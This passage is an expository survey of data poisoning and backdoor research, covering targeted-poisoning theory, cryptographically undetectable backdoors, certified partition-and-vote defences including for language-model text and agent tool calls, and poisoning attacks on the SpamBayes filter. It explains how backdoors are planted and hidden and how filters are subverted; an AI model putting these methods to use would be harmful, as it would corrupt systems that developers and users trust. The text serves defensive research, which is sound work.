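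*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) calls this share the attackable rate and gives an example where it is almost unrelated to the error rate. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all benign, and each candidate classifier flags one interval as malicious. The learner picks the longest interval that contains no training example. With 999 honest examples scattered at random, the longest gap typically covers about 0.75% of the range, so the classifier is about 99.25% accurate.

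Suppose an attacker wants one particular number flagged, and the gap around it has the average width of 0.1%. The attacker adds about 580 correctly labelled examples to split all the longer gaps, until the target's gap is the longest one left. The poisoned classifier is now 99.9% accurate, which is better than before, but it is wrong on the target. The same attack works for every number outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%.

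A learner that picks the shortest interval would flag nothing here, however much correctly labelled data it received. Both learners choose from the same candidates and fit the training data perfectly. They differ only in how they choose between candidates that fit the data equally well, and a targeted attacker exploits that choice.

### VC dimension and the cost of being a target

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the usual measure of how much freedom a set of candidates has. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination. In the toy intrusion detector, some threshold flags a connection at 50 requests a second and another lets it through, but no threshold flags a connection at 10 while letting one at 50 through, so the VC dimension is 1. Candidates that flag a band of rates can label any two rates in all four ways, but they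 can't flag the lowest and highest of three rates while passing the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension of linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, is the number of features plus one.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that the lowest achievable error against a targeted attacker is proportional to *d*η, where *d* is the VC dimension and η is the share of the training data that the attacker can replace. They assume that one of the candidate classifiers labels all the honest data correctly and that the defender has unlimited computing power.

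A variation on the Kearns–Li tie shows where the factor *d* comes from. Suppose the candidates can label one common input and 50 rare ones in every combination, and each rare input makes up 0.1% of the honest data. An attacker who adds about 0.1% more data can match the honest copies of one rare input with falsely labelled ones, so the learner can only guess its label. If the attacker has to choose that input before knowing which one will be tested, only 0.1% of future inputs are in doubt. A targeted attacker knows which input will be tested and can use all the false copies on it, so all 50 rare inputs are vulnerable, which is 5% of future inputs.

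The defence that achieves the limit splits the training set into blocks, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With 100,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned, it uses 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The poisoned examples can affect at most 100 blocks, so the vote goes wrong only if at least 250 of the other classifiers are wrong about the same input. With a VC dimension of 10, this argument limits the share of vulnerable inputs to roughly 20%. That is a weak guarantee against an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, although Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

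The general rule doesn't improve for the defender when the attacker can't replace examples or use false labels. Blum and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add *t* correctly labelled examples. They found that a defender needs on the order of *dt*/ε honest examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the attackable rate below ε, and that for some sets of candidates no learner can succeed with fewer. The attackable rate is therefore about *d* times the attacker's share, as before.

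Some sets of candidates can be much better or worse than this when the attacker can add unlimited clean-label data. Learners for thresholds and intervals can still achieve a low attackable rate. For linear classifiers with two or more features, no learner can guarantee a low rate unless the data lie some distance from the boundary, and even then the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, can need exponentially many examples to withstand a single added example.

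### When the attacker's share shrinks

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that if the attacker's share of the dataset shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, any set of rules that is learnable without an attack is still learnable under a targeted one. If the share stays fixed, the attacker can in the worst case push the expected error towards 100%.

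One of their proofs uses a simple learner that trains only on a small random sample. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned and the learner picks 100 at random, the chance that it picks any poisoned ones is at most 1%. The proof assumes the attacker can't predict which examples are picked. If they can, a version of the block-and-vote method still works, and it also reports how many changes each prediction can withstand.

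Ordinary training lacks this protection. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single added example can plant a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of deep network. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the honest examples, only general facts such as how many there are and how large the inputs can be. The paper does not address whether a filter would catch the added example. Gao and colleagues also tested several standard methods on real data and observed that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and that two common remedies for overfitting did not help.

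### When no candidate is perfect

Targeted attacks are much more effective when no perfect classifier exists, as in most real problems. For example, a learner that sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts the next one will be wrong half the time, whatever its method. Suppose an attacker who knows the next toss adds 200 false ones, about 2% of the data. The numbers of heads and tails in 10,000 fair tosses typically differ by only about 100, so the attacker can nearly always make the wrong side the majority. A learner that predicts the majority is then wrong about 98% of the time.

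Hanneke and colleagues showed that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found that a randomised learner can overcome it. Their learner picks a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its number of training mistakes, much like the randomised forecaster described earlier, so a few false examples change the odds only slightly. A learner can achieve the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers before choosing the poison.

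The smallest achievable increase in error is now about √(*d*η), up to logarithmic factors. With a VC dimension of 10 and an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, *d*η is 1% but its square root is 10%. To halve the damage, a defender has to cut the attacker's share to a quarter of its original size.

### Predictions that report their own limits

The certificates that Gao and colleagues studied guarantee that a prediction is stable under poisoning, but not that it is correct. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) designed a learner that outputs, with each prediction, how much corruption the training set could contain without making that prediction wrong.

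For each possible label of the new input, the learner finds the candidate rule that gives that label and makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. The true rule can make mistakes only on corrupted examples. So if every candidate that gives a particular label makes at least ten mistakes, that label can be correct only if at least ten examples are corrupted.

On the toy detector's original data, this condition holds for a connection at 50 requests a second, so the learner calls it malicious and guarantees that answer against nine corrupted examples. For the legitimate customer at 25 requests a second, whom a single added example blocked, thresholds above and below 25 both fit the data perfectly, so the learner gives no guarantee.

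Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner offering this guarantee on every dataset can extend it to more inputs. The share of inputs covered depends heavily on the number of features. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a ball, with 1% poison and plenty of examples, they calculate that the guarantee covers more than 80% of inputs when there are nine features. With 100 features, the same formula guarantees coverage of only about 34%, and with 900 it guarantees none. These figures assume an attacker who can replace chosen examples. For an attacker who can, roughly, only add examples, they also give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers on certain well-behaved distributions.

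The defender also needs an estimate of how much poison the training data contains, because the reported number only measures how much a prediction could withstand. The guarantee fails if the true rule is not among the candidates, although Balcan and colleagues have a weaker version for that case.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A defender who cannot prevent poisoning can inspect the finished model instead, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspection can fail completely. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, without the bank noticing.

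The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, and when the signature is valid, the altered classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. However, someone who reads the model's parameters might notice the signature check.

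The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The company follows the method faithfully on the bank's data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input flips the classifier's answer. Distinguishing these numbers from numbers drawn properly is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for another simple network relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

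*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this line of work to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights. An attacker can plant certain backdoors in these networks that leave no statistical trace, so even unlimited computing power would not help the inspector find them.

In all these constructions the attacker chooses a model's parameters or the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only publish web pages or send emails can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning could achieve the same thing, because existing defences can often detect the statistical traces that poisoned data leave inside a network.

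### Removing or flagging a backdoor

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method comes from research on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, with results that wrap around at some limit, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum almost every time.

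The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is nearly linear and the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region. The defender runs the model on two random inputs on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from those predictions, instead of running it on the suspicious input itself. Repeating this and taking the median keeps a few bad predictions from skewing the result. The attacker can't control which inputs the defender uses, so a backdoor that affects only rare inputs is useless. But extrapolation magnifies ordinary errors, and with 100 features, the basic version requires the model's typical predictions to be 2,000 times as precise as the corrected prediction.

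This defence works regardless of how the backdoor got into the model, so it also covers data injection. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution of data, and nobody has shown that email or web text has the simple structure their methods need. The 2022 paper proposed a different remedy, which averages the model's answers over random changes to the input, but it fails if the trigger changes the input by more than the defender expected.

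*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can detect a backdoor trigger as it is input to a classifier. In the paper's game, an attacker is given a randomly chosen trigger and replaces the original classifier with one that classifies the trigger differently but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the altered classifier with its trigger or the original classifier with an ordinary input, and must decide which.

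A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is again the VC dimension. The method trains new classifiers on random inputs labelled by the suspect model and compares their majority vote with the model's answer. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the new classifiers' training data rarely includes its effects, so they predict the original answer, which differs from the backdoored one. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to detect this way.

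The necessary computation may be impractical. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, assuming a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that how it works is hard to work out from its code. But any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Their attacker can again choose the altered classifier directly.

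### What an attacker can hide by adding data

Theorems confirm that added data can install a backdoor. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) considers an attacker who adds mislabelled examples carrying a trigger. The trigger leaves the features that matter for honest data unchanged and appears in some other feature. With enough examples, minimising training error produces a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs and gives the attacker's chosen label to nearly all inputs that carry the trigger. Hiding the backdoor is a separate problem, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that none of the poisoning attacks it reviews has a formal guarantee of undetectability.

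Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, rules out one important kind of hiding. In this kind, the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

1. Training on those examples produces a model that misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally otherwise.
2. The training procedure has therefore learned the secret rule from labelled examples, because anyone can read the rule's verdict on an input from whether the model misbehaves.
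3. A defender who has equally many inputs, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same procedure and obtain their own copy of the rule.

An attacker cannot use injected data to teach a model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as one based on a secret signature key. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the number at one position, models trained on 10,000 triggers followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's copies were 85–93% accurate. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides did no better than chance on new inputs, even though the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples.

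The defender in this theorem needs a representative set of known triggers, which may be very hard to get. Kaneko also tried generating such a set with an existing tool that searches a model for triggers. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases that had to appear together. With ten phrases, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key. Someone injecting data is free to do this, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hiding this way. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor.

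For an attacker who can only add data, the results on single targets are more worrying than those on undetectable backdoors, because Blum and colleagues' limit applies directly to such an attacker, even one who never uses a false label, while the cryptographic constructions require control over the model or its training. But nobody has proved that a defender can always find an injected backdoor. A defender who keeps the training set has every example the attacker added but doesn't know which ones they are, and Kaneko's result applies to a defender who starts with labelled triggers.

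## Certificates computed for particular models

A defender who can't tell which examples an attacker added may still be able to get a certificate that those examples did not change a given prediction. A program computes each certificate for one training set and one training procedure, and often for a single prediction, so certificates are much narrower than the theorems above, which hold for whole classes of learners. But they don't require the defender to assume anything about the distribution of the honest data.

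The guarantee that the toy intrusion detector tolerates nine added examples was a certificate worked out by hand. Certifying a neural network is much harder, because nobody can retrain it on every dataset an attacker might produce. Defenders can either train in a way that limits any one example's influence, or train as usual and calculate bounds on the models that training could produce.

### Partition and vote

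Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each example by training many small models instead of one large one.

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a number, assigns every training example to one of *k* parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*.
2. The defender trains one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
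3. To classify a new input, the defender runs all *k* models and returns the answer with the most votes.

Hanneke and colleagues' optimal learner uses the same idea of blocks and votes. The hash also makes each example's part depend only on the example itself, so an attacker can't push honest examples into different parts by adding new ones. Each added example affects only the model trained on its part. This requires training to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

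Suppose 151 models vote "benign" and 60 vote "malicious". The certificate is computed for the worst case, in which each added example gives the attacker complete control over one model. Each switched vote lowers the "benign" count by one and raises the "malicious" count by one, so after 45 switches the count is 106 to 105. The attacker therefore cannot change the answer with 45 insertions, however well designed, but could with 46.

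Altering an existing example may move it to a different part and so affect two models. The same certificate therefore covers only 22 alterations.

The defender doesn't need to start with clean data. If 30 of the collected examples are already poison, removing them would change at most 30 votes, so the answer is the one the clean data would have produced.

### How large the budgets are

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes). The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

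| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified budget for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Ordinary networks trained on all the images exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. The defence therefore lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on MNIST's digits and by at least 20 on CIFAR-10's photographs. The budgets are about 0.85% of the data for MNIST and 0.018% for CIFAR-10.

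The difference comes from how much a model can learn from its part. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on only about 20 digits and is right half the time, but the vote is still right on 93% of images. Photographs are harder to classify, and a model trained on 1,000 of them is right only 56% of the time. More parts raise the highest possible budget, which is half the number of parts, but they make each model less accurate and divide the votes more. On CIFAR-10, using 250 parts instead of 50 reduced the certified budget.

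*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that a limit of this kind applies to every defence. According to the conjecture, if even the best learner needs *n* examples to get an input right, a training set of *N* examples can withstand only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Withstanding more poisoned examples would then require either more data or a model that learns from fewer examples.

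Levine and Feizi's variant for flipped labels shows how much data-efficient learning can help. All the models first learn general visual features from all the images, without labels, and each then learns from the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote was 89% accurate, and for half the test images it was guaranteed to withstand 392 flipped labels. The guarantee assumes that the images are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds new ones.

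### When the attacker also changes the input

When a test input contains a backdoor trigger, a partition certificate can still show that the added examples did not change the model's answer on that input, but it doesn't show that the answer would be the same without the trigger.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies predictions against an attacker who both poisons the training data and alters the test input. In one version, the defender combines partitioning with random noise on the test input and returns the most common answer across the models and noise samples. Suppose there are two classes and 100 parts, and a randomly chosen model with fresh noise gives the leading answer 95% of the time. Ten inserted examples can reduce that to 85% at worst. If the trigger also moves the input by half a standard deviation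 of the noise, the paper's formula gives a worst case of about 78%, which is still a majority, so the prediction doesn't change.

The guarantee covers only small triggers, because larger ones would require more noise, which would also hide the details the model needs to classify the image. One set of MNIST experiments allowed a total change of 0.2 to the test image, which on the usual scale is less than turning one black pixel white. A visible sticker would far exceed that limit. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Another version uses noise during training instead of partitioning, and it requires the defender to train many models to estimate how often each answer comes up.

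### Bounds on every model that training could reach

Partition-and-vote requires the defender to replace one model with hundreds or thousands. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a single model and calculates how much an attacker could have changed its parameters.

At each step of a neural network's training, the program computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that example. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the average loss. Abstract Gradient Training keeps a range for each parameter instead of a single value.

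1. Every parameter starts at a known value, so its range has no width.
2. For each honest example in the batch, the program calculates the lowest and highest gradient possible, given the current parameter ranges.
3. It assumes that the attacker replaces up to *n* examples in the batch with the ones that would move each parameter furthest. Training must cap every gradient at some limit κ, because otherwise a single example could have an unlimited effect.
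4. It updates the ranges to include every possible result and moves on to the next batch.
5. After the last step, it checks whether every set of parameters within the final ranges gives the same answer to the test input.

With batches of 1,000, a gradient cap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.002 and so moves a parameter by at most 0.0002. Over 500 steps, that adds up to 0.1. The true ranges are wider because uncertainty about the parameters makes the next gradients uncertain.

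Training with the simplest version of the method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. For flipped labels on MNIST, it computed bounds in a few seconds, whereas training the 3,000 models for partition-and-vote took about 20 hours. But partition-and-vote gave stronger guarantees in every case Sosnin and colleagues tested. Their calculation is pessimistic because it lets the attacker pick a different set of examples for each parameter, while a real attacker must pick one set for all parameters. The bounds are also looser for problems with many classes than for problems with two.

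So far the method has worked on small networks or on the last layers of larger ones. In one experiment, a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units predicted household electricity use. Another experiment used a modest-sized image network to classify retinal scans. The researchers first trained it on three of the four classes in the data, then certified only the fine-tuning of its final layer, which used batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the fourth class. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. That is a large number, but the guarantee holds only if the earlier training was clean.

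The certificate also assumes that the starting parameters and the order of the examples stay fixed. An inserted example must therefore be treated as replacing the example that would have been in its place. But in real training, adding data could reshuffle all the batches.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, eliminate the pessimism by describing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Some of its variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if the attacker changes a given example and 0 if not. A solver searches for the most damaging attack and also tries to prove an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When the attack it finds does as much damage as this limit allows, the defender knows that no attack can be worse.

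Computing exact certificates is very slow. The experiments used linear models with at most ten features and between 80 and 320 training examples, with a time limit of one hour. On a set of 100 examples, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With more flips, it still produced a valid guarantee, though not necessarily the best one. The faster methods guaranteed only 0% accuracy on these problems.

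The 2025 paper measured the same trade-off on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which might have a flipped label. The fast method took about two seconds and gave parameter ranges with a total width of 340, while the exact method took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15. Much of what the fast method fails to certify may therefore be safe, but checking this with the exact method is practical only for tiny models.

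### Certificates for generated text

A classifier picks one of a few answers, whereas a language model repeatedly picks one of tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition-and-vote to this setting. The models vote on the next token, the winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there.

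Any change in a classifier's answer may be serious, but most changes to generated text are harmless because the same advice can be phrased in many ways. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two guarantees. A passage is stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such attack can make the model produce a specified harmful output, even if the wording can change in other ways.

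Suppose 20 models vote on the next word after "Mix the bleach with". Ten vote for "water", eight for "cold" and two for "ammonia". Switching one vote from "water" to "cold" produces a tie, so the winning word is not guaranteed to stay the same after even one inserted example. But "ammonia" cannot win with four insertions, because four switched votes would give it at most six. That would leave at least 14 votes for the two harmless words, so one of them would have at least seven.

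The certified budget for a longer passage is the smallest budget of any token in it. Generation is slow because all the models have to vote before any of them can continue. Ghitu and Wicker also tried having each model write five tokens at a time and vote on the whole phrase, which cuts the computation for validity certificates to about a fifth. With much longer phrases, nearly every model may write something slightly different, and the voting margins become small.

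Their largest experiment tested agents, which act by issuing tool calls (structured commands, such as an instruction to transfer money). They split 50,000 examples of calls to 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about one billion parameters on each part. They counted every valid call other than the chosen one as harmful. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce one of those harmful calls. The maximum with 500 votes is 250, so nearly all the models must have voted for the same call.

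The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. The certificates also cover the ensemble's incorrect choices. The comparison does not include a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much partitioning reduces accuracy.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough processors to run them all at once, the delay would mostly disappear, but the defender would still have to run 500 models. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median budget to 163.

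The results for preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between two answers, are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such choices into 20 parts and tested three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts for which each guarantee held, as a range across the three models.

| Guarantee for the first token of the response | One poisoned example | Nine poisoned examples |
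|---|---|---|
| It cannot change, using a simple vote | 86–95% | 10–46% |
| It cannot change, using a vote with a run-off | 100% | 42–62% |
| It cannot become the start of a given unsafe answer | 100% | 26–55% |

The guarantees covered only a short part of longer passages. With the run-off, an average of about eight tokens were stable against one poisoned example, and about one token was stable against nine. To test validity, Ghitu and Wicker assumed at each position that the model had already written the preceding part of the unsafe answer, and checked whether an attack could make it continue. An attack could not do so for an average of 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example, or for eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples.

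The paper reports much higher figures, over 92% for the first token even with nine poisoned examples, when the attacker must use the same poison to succeed on many prompts. An attacker who cares about only one prompt does not face that restriction. The paper's definition and theorem are also inconsistent about whether the calculation counts the prompts on which the attack fails or those on which it succeeds, so these figures deserve less weight than those in the table.

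Some of the certified robustness may also come from models giving bland responses. Ghitu and Wicker noticed that later phrases in a response were often harder to attack than earlier ones, because the models tended to settle into the same stock refusal. Splitting the training data into small parts made this worse, since each model had less to learn from. Models that give the same refusal despite training on different data are easy to certify, just as a detector that blocks all traffic is immune to poisoning.

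Ghitu and Wicker then ran a published backdoor attack that altered about 10% of the preference data. The altered answers mentioned a chosen company, politician or topic (the target) whenever the prompt ended with a fixed question (the trigger). In models trained on all the data at once, the trigger made the target appear up to 49 percentage points more often than in a clean model. With the ensembles, the increase was always below 6 points.

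The certificates don't cover this attack, because 10% of the data is enough to put poison in all 20 parts. For the same reason, clean models outvoting poisoned ones cannot explain the result. Voting may have suppressed phrases that each model produced only some of the time. Each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and may not have learned the backdoor in that time. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the attack was not adaptive, so the amount of poison the ensemble can withstand may be anywhere between the nine examples certified and the 10% tested.

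### What lies outside a certificate

To use a certificate, a defender has to estimate how much poison the data could contain, and counting examples may be the wrong way to do it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, point out that developers often buy or license fine-tuning data from several sources, and a malicious source can corrupt everything it supplies. A vendor that supplied 1,000 of the 50,000 tool-call examples could poison all 1,000, which is four times the median certified budget.

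If the defender knows where each example came from, one remedy is to put each vendor's data in its own part, so that a vendor controls only one vote. This requires many vendors, each with enough data to train a useful model. Narang and colleagues also train a separate model on each source, but they combine the models' predictions to generate text and then train a new model on that text. In the simplest version, the score for each possible next token is the lowest probability any model gives it, so a phrase that only one source teaches rarely appears. The method assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour, and it is supported by experiments, not certificates.

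Stability certificates compare a model's answer with the one it would have given without the attacker's examples, but that original answer may itself be harmful. Narang and colleagues mention a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names, overlooking that the names were archaic, and the model began to behave in unrelated conversations as if it were in the nineteenth century. There was no attacker, so there were no poisoned examples for a poison budget to count. Validity certificates deal with harm more directly, but only for outputs that the defender has listed. A certificate that rules out one dangerous sentence doesn't cover a paraphrase of it, or a subtle flaw in code that nobody thought to list.

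The hardest problem is scaling these certificates to pretraining. The certificates for generated text cover only post-training. All 500 tool-call models began as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote. In the language-model experiments described later, 250 inserted documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To certify pretraining against that many documents with the same method, a developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models, even if their votes were always unanimous. Each would be trained on about 0.2% of the text. Fine-tuning on 100 examples can work because it builds on what the model learned in pretraining, whereas pretraining starts from scratch.

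## Experiments on spam filters and image classifiers

A certificate gives an amount of poison that a model can withstand. For most systems in real use, nobody can compute a useful certificate, so attacks are the main evidence of how much poison those systems can take. A successful attack shows that a certain amount is enough to break a model, but a failed attack doesn't show that the model can withstand that amount, because the attack may have been a poor one.

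### The attacks on SpamBayes

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, to make it block legitimate mail. If the filter blocked enough of it, its owner would switch the filter off and see all the spam. A more selective attacker might want the owner to miss one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

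The emails came from a public collection of 92,189 messages. Most of the 39,399 legitimate ones were from the energy company Enron, whose emails became public after a court case. For the main experiments, the researchers drew an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the inbox into ten parts, trained the filter on nine of them plus the attack messages, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on each part once.

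The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter's owner always labelled attack mail as spam. Because that label was correct, these were clean-label attacks, although the term came into use a decade later.

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If *a* is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate ones, the raw score is

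*P* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a prior value. With the default settings that Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives, the prior is 0.5 and its strength is 1. The final score is then

(0.5 + *nP*)/(1 + *n*),

where *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word.

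A word that occurs in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages has a raw score of 0 and a final score of 0.5/11, or about 0.05. Suppose an attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the owner labels them all as spam. The word is now in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, compared with 0.2% of legitimate ones. Its raw score rises to 0.908 and its final score to about 0.90, so the filter now treats the word as good evidence of spam instead of legitimate mail.

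The scores of common words barely change. A word that appears in 4,000 of the legitimate messages and 3,000 of the spam goes from 0.429 to 0.432, and SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 anyway. It combines the word scores furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, into a message score. A message that scores above 0.9 counts as spam, and one at or below 0.15 counts as legitimate. The filter marks anything in between as "unsure", which the researchers considered nearly as bad for legitimate mail as a spam verdict, because the owner has to sort it by hand.

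Each word's score depends only on the messages that contain that word and on the totals, so adding a word to an attack message doesn't weaken the effect of the others. The best attack message would therefore contain every word the victim might receive. The dictionary attack approximates this with a long word list. Nelson's dissertation gives the following results for 101 attack messages, about 1% of the inbox.

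| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups | 37% |
| 25,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups | 19% |
| 98,568 words from an English dictionary | 18% |

The 2008 paper reports 36% for the 90,000-word list. A list of 25,000 words from Usenet posts did as much damage as a dictionary four times as long, because the posts contain slang and common misspellings, as real email does. Changing the size of the inbox or its proportion of spam made little difference.

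The 1% figure counts messages, and Nelson and colleagues point out that attack messages this long make up a much larger share of the words. At 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original inbox. At 101 messages the ratio would be about 3.2, so roughly three quarters of the words in the training set would come from the attacker. A limit on message length would force the attacker to send more messages but would not prevent the attack. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 words. An attacker who kept to that length could split the list's 90,000 words across 18 messages, and 101 copies would then take 1,818 messages, or about 15% of the enlarged inbox.

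The dictionary attack reveals more about a weakness in SpamBayes than about the limits of learning in general. Under Kearns and Li's assumptions, the fewest-disagreements rule would keep the average error to about 4% when an attacker controls 1% of the data. But SpamBayes never checks how many training messages the finished filter misclassifies, and after a dictionary attack that filter would misclassify a great many.

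The focused attack targets a single legitimate message and needs far fewer words. The attacker guesses some of the words that the message will contain, such as the names of a rival company and its products, and sends spam containing them. In Barreno's version of the experiment, 300 attack messages changed the filter's verdict on all 20 targets when the attacker knew half of each target's words. Three quarters of the verdicts became "spam" and the rest "unsure". Nelson found that 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000 changed the verdict more than 90% of the time.

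In the 2008 paper, 100 attack messages in an inbox of 5,000 changed only 32% of verdicts when the attacker guessed each word with a probability of one half. The share was nearly three times as high in the later experiments, which used the same filter and basic attack. Nelson attributes the difference to two changes in the method. The later experiments gave the attacker exactly half of the words each time, instead of a number that varied by chance, and they left out targets with 100 words or fewer.

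Nelson also dropped the assumption that attack mail is always labelled as spam. The attacker sends harmless-looking text from newspapers or books under the headers they will later use for spam. If the owner doesn't mark these messages as spam, the filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail. By controlling less than 10% of the training data, the attacker got almost 90% of the later spam through. Nelson concedes that the case for this attack is less compelling because it depends on careless labelling. The dictionary and focused attacks work even when the owner labels mail carefully, though they might do less harm to a filter such as SpamAssassin, which combines the same kind of learning with handwritten rules.

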